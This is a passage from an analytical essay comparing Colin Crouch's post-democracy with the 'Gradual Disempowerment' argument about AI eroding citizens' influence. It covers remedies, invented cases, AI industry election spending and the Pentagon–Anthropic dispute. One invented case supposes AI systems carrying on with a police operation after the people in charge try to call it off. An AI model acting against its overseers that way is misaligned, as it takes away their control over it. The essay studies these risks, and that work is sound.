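Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI system that warns them of threats and represents them in politics. There are small signs of how this might work. Page describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. He also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which using AI to research political questions improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones about as much as an ordinary internet search did. In *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues argue that AI could also help people with different views find common ground.

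But a citizen can know what her government is doing and still be unable to stop it. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens any AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest. He adds that people have foreseen disasters such as world wars and still failed to coordinate against them. AI advisers are therefore most useful while elections, courts and strikes still work, because citizens can act on the advice.

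### Is there time to respond?

Another objection is that society changes more slowly than technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that people and organisations will set the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see existing institutions as a source of stability and think slower change can give people time. They also say these institutions need serious reform, so the delay helps only if people use it to reform them.

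A slow change may not alarm people enough to make them act. The economy could boom while people's influence shrinks, and Duvenaud expects the early years to look very good for the average person. Even a gradual process may not be slow, though, and Mowshowitz thinks this one could take only a few years.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises the paper for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse and for imagining a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The paper does discuss unrest, but mostly as something that a government with AI could suppress. Duvenaud goes further and predicts that millions of unemployed people would have time to protest, and that governments would crack down on them to avoid collapse. Jedlička's criticism is strong because such a crackdown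 would be an open conflict that citizens might win, quite different from a quiet loss of influence while elections still work.

### Remedies and measurements

Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of important decisions and limit what AI systems may own, along with progressive taxes on AI revenue and social norms against AI that acts too independently. They expect these limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because each one gives up some of the benefits of AI. The more benefits a rule gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country with strict limits may also fall behind one without them, and the world's strongest economies could end up being those whose citizens have the least power. International agreements would help, but they too would come under growing pressure.

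Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that more voting would not be enough, since AI could shape the culture in which voters form their opinions. For the long run, it calls for research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems serving human interests, and it acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

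"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes ways to measure the problem. For the economy, it suggests tracking the shares of income that go to workers and to AI, and how many major company decisions AI systems make. For politics, it suggests tracking the complexity of laws, the use of AI in courts and security forces, and how much democratic procedures still influence what governments do. Duvenaud told Wiblin about a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track such changes over time.

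The measure of democratic influence matters most for citizens and will be the hardest to get right. It is close to policy responsiveness, and political scientists still disagree about how much influence average Americans have. An index could quite easily show that a government now uses AI in its courts and tax offices, but it would be much harder to show that voters have less influence as a result.

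## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Crouch does not appear in the reference list of the January 2025 version of "Gradual Disempowerment", so there is no reason to think the paper's resemblance to his work comes from his influence. A few other writers come close to connecting the two subjects. Farkas and Mondon (2025), in *The roots of reactionary tech oligarchy*, argue that decades of "post-democratic" politics helped technology billionaires to gain power, but their subject is the billionaires' support for authoritarian movements. The Battleground's *Post-Democracy for Beginners* pairs Crouch with the Italian jurist Danilo Zolo, who argued in 1992 that modern government had become too complex for voters to follow, and mentions "algorithmic manipulation" as one of today's obstacles. Neither discusses gradual disempowerment, so this section compares the two arguments directly.

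### Five points of comparison

The closest similarity between the two accounts is that elections, parliaments and free debate continue. Crouch makes this part of the definition of post-democracy, but Kulveit and colleagues treat it as only one possible stage, and elections might not survive the later stages. Post-democracy therefore resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

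The two accounts differ over who gains power. In Crouch's, it passes from one set of people to another, and a journalist could name the managers, lobbyists and party leaders who now hold it. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for a human elite, but they describe another outcome in which no human holds power, because everyone in charge of something defers to AI systems and nobody directs society as a whole. Citizens can expose an elite, tax it or vote out its political allies, but they would have nobody to bargain with if no human had gained power.

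Post-democracy and gradual disempowerment arise in similar ways, since neither requires anyone to plan it. In Crouch's account, a minister cuts a tax because another country might cut it first, and ministers could adopt AI for much the same reason. But the causes Crouch describes, globalisation and the fading of old identities, left people doing the work of government, while AI could replace them. The two processes are most alike in public services. A ministry that lets an AI system draft its regulations could lose its human drafters, and with them anyone able to judge the drafts, just as governments in Crouch's account lose their expertise to contractors.

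The comparison is weakest on citizens' power to withhold their work. In a post-democracy they have lost much of their organisation, but their work is still worth something. If Britain's nurses and lorry drivers had stopped work for a month in 2004, the country would have been in serious trouble, whoever was writing its laws. If AI could do those jobs, even perfectly organised citizens could still have little that the government needed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, made this point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She said that anyone who wants to launch a coup or run Amazon today needs many other people to cooperate, and that she expects AI to remove that limit.

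This affects how easily people could reverse each condition. Crouch thought the causes of post-democracy would be hard to undo, but citizens who became politically active could still use the vote, the courts and their own economic weight. *Position*, the conference version of the newer argument, warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. Hadshar suggests why a regime built on AI might last longer than earlier ones. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. Several powers might also use AI systems to enforce a deal among themselves forever, although she says it is unclear whether this is technically possible. Her reasons apply to a late stage, because a new government could switch the systems off while people still do most of the work and carry the weapons.

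### Three invented cases

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would make AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. The companies' lobbyists write most of the amendments, a former committee adviser explains them to his old colleagues, and the tests end up voluntary. This is post-democracy as Crouch defines it, and it doesn't depend on AI, since banks or oil companies could have done the same. The next parliament could make the tests compulsory if enough voters cared.

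Suppose a parliament's budget office builds an AI system to forecast the effects of taxes and spending. Its forecasts are better than those of the office's economists, so members start to adopt whatever budget it recommends. Twenty years later, the economists have retired and nobody can check the system's reasoning. The state owns the system, no company profits from its advice, and no group has been steering it. Members still debate and vote. Post-democracy does not describe this case, because no elite is making the decisions, but citizens have still lost influence over the budget.

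Parliaments already defer to experts whose judgement most members cannot assess, such as central bankers. But other economists can criticise a central bank's reasoning, and a government can appoint a different governor. Members would have the right to reject the AI system's budget, but they would have no idea what to put in its place. The people who built the system chose its aims, and they could fairly be called a hidden elite if they understood the results and could change them. If they can no longer explain the system's advice, they have no more control than the members do.

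In the last case, a few ministers and company heads govern through AI. Hadshar describes how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but biased AI systems run by technology companies help the parties choose candidates, who compete to offer jobless voters the most generous payments. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. So far this is an extreme form of post-democracy. But suppose the oligarchs later try to call off a police operation and the AI systems carry on regardless. If the oligarchs dismissed the human officers years ago, they have now lost power too, though an ordinary citizen might not notice any difference that day.

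These cases differ in whether any group of people could still change the decision if it wanted to, and understand what it was doing. The oligarchs' case also suggests that post-democracy could make gradual disempowerment easier. A small elite that wants to hand a task to AI has few people to persuade, and the citizens who might object have already lost their influence.

### From the internet to AI

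Crouch's argument comes nearest to AI where he changes his mind about the internet. He first welcomed it as a tool for citizens' groups, but by 2020 he had watched very rich people use it to send millions of citizens targeted messages from hidden sources, and he found it hard to imagine "a more perfectly post-democratic form of politics".

Crouch had focused on what citizens' groups could do with a cheap new tool and paid too little attention to what much richer users could do with it. People who hope that AI will strengthen citizens could make the same mistake. Hadshar, for example, thinks AI tools might let a majority coordinate faster and push harder for its own interests. Crouch still says that social media give a voice to people who never had one, and his experience doesn't show that Hadshar is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask who will have the better AI tools.

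Of the writing about AI, Jackson and Woolley's *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) comes closest to Crouch's picture, although its notes do not mention him. They warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power further, "preserving only the façade of democracy". The essay's Spanish edition, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), gives an example from before today's chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million responses. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third from a single computer science student. The consultation was open to everybody and looked like a huge success, but only a minority of the comments came from real citizens. AI makes such fake comments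 easier to produce and harder to spot.

Jackson and Woolley also suggest that technology billionaires may prefer to keep the façade of democracy because a strong autocrat would threaten their independence. This is a useful addition to Crouch's account, which explains better why power moves than why the people who gain it leave democratic institutions alone. Jackson and Woolley also claim that older oligarchs wanted to capture the state, while the new promoters of AI want to replace it. The global firm in Crouch's account does not want to replace the state, because it seeks contracts and privileges that only a state can give. Jackson and Woolley's evidence for their claim is mostly about what some rich executives believe, and it does not show that those executives could replace a state.

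Jackson and Woolley set aside the danger of runaway AI and assume that people will keep choosing how to use the technology. Like Crouch, they describe a democratic façade behind which people hold power. Their account supports the comparison for futures in which an elite gains, but they say little about futures in which nobody gains.

### The argument from analogy

Someone worried about AI could use Crouch's work as a precedent:

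1. Democratic forms have outlived citizens' influence before.
2. AI strengthens the causes that pulled the two apart.
3. So stable elections would not show that citizens still have influence.

The first step is enough to support a weak version of the conclusion. If democratic institutions have once stayed in place while citizens lost influence, their presence is poor evidence that citizens have influence. The claim that AI will probably cause such a loss also requires the second step.

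The first step, that citizens have lost influence, is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much influence average Americans have now, let alone how much they had in 1950. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) challenges the step for a different reason. It argues that modern democracies combined voting with economic inequality from the start, so a state that fails to hold economic power to account is working normally, and that it is "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to keep AI in check. If citizens never had much influence, they could not have lost it, but the conclusion would still hold because elections would never have been good evidence of their influence. The paper's claim is too sweeping, though, since voters got redistribution and stronger workers' rights even though many business owners opposed them.

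The populist victories of 2016 also count against the first step, because they show that voters could still defeat the political establishment. Crouch never claimed that post-democracy was complete, and the victories show that it wasn't. They also suggest a better test than whether elections are stable: whether voters ever get a result that powerful people tried to prevent, and whether policy then changes.

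People who elect a populist to take back control may instead get a government that frees AI companies from oversight. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, argues that populist leaders and large technology firms both see regulators and courts as obstacles, though for different reasons.

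The second step has a problem, because Crouch's elites still needed workers and voters. AI may strengthen one of the causes he identified, since companies could gain new power over governments that rely on their systems. But the main danger in the newer argument is that governments stop needing people, which isn't one of Crouch's causes. The precedent is therefore a poor guide to how bad things could get. Life in a post-democracy has been tolerable while elites needed people, and AI might remove that need.

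AI might even weaken the other cause, the fading of political identities. If the work of millions of people lost its value, they might have to fight for their standing as citizens, as workers without the vote once did, and they would have a clear answer to Crouch's question, "Who am I, politically?" They might still lose to a government that could do without them, but they would not be confused and scattered like the voters in *Post-Democracy*. The analogy is a good reason to distrust elections as evidence of influence, but it is much less useful for predicting what AI will do.

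### The AI industry's election spending

Something like the first invented case has happened recently in the United States. Many technology companies want to stop individual states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted by signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

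They also had allies in the 2026 elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, were trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures. The two leading networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York State legislator. He lost in June. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from people connected with OpenAI, also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges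 this broke disclosure rules.

The general election went worse for the industry. Super PACs put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races, and Sledge reports that they changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most of the Republicans they backed lost their races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it is one side in that dispute, and the Republicans may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

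The money and the hidden donors fit Crouch's account well. The results fit it less well, because an elite that controls the agenda should be able to keep an awkward subject out of public debate, and Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." But the spending's main effect may not show up in election results. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write a bill, and nobody will count that as a defeat for voters. None of this is evidence of gradual disempowerment, because the donors, candidates and voters were all people who could have acted differently.

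### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Crouch describes firms that get their way by threatening to go elsewhere, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set conditions for the US government and failed. It wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation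 under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case is a reason not to assume that AI companies can dictate to governments. But it may be a poor guide to weaker states, because the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer. The European Union, by contrast, depends on outside suppliers for its core AI infrastructure, as Fortunato points out.

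The ruling was not clearly a victory for citizens either. One can defend it on democratic grounds, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the army operates. But Anthropic's conditions would have limited the government's power to watch its own people. Hadshar argues more generally that government oversight of AI companies may stop a company from seizing power but can also help officials abuse theirs. A supplier that sets conditions is a little like a soldier who refuses an order, and if AI replaces the soldiers, suppliers may be among the few people left who can refuse.

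### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, November 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, November 2026). Axios stood by its story.

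The leaders were arguing about openly surrendering power to AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a loss of influence that nobody decides on. Voters can reject a party that promises to let a machine govern, but they cannot easily reject thousands of separate decisions by offices that each want to save money. Amodei's reply, which distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car, shows how one could turn into the other. The distinction is clear enough for a car, but forecasting a deficit and drafting a clause of a tax law are also tasks. An AI system that did enough of them would be doing much of the work of government, even if no one had proposed that it should govern.

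Crouch might have been struck that the heads and employees of a few companies were the ones debating whether human beings should go on governing themselves. By his standard, citizens in a strong democracy would have put that question on the agenda through their own organisations.
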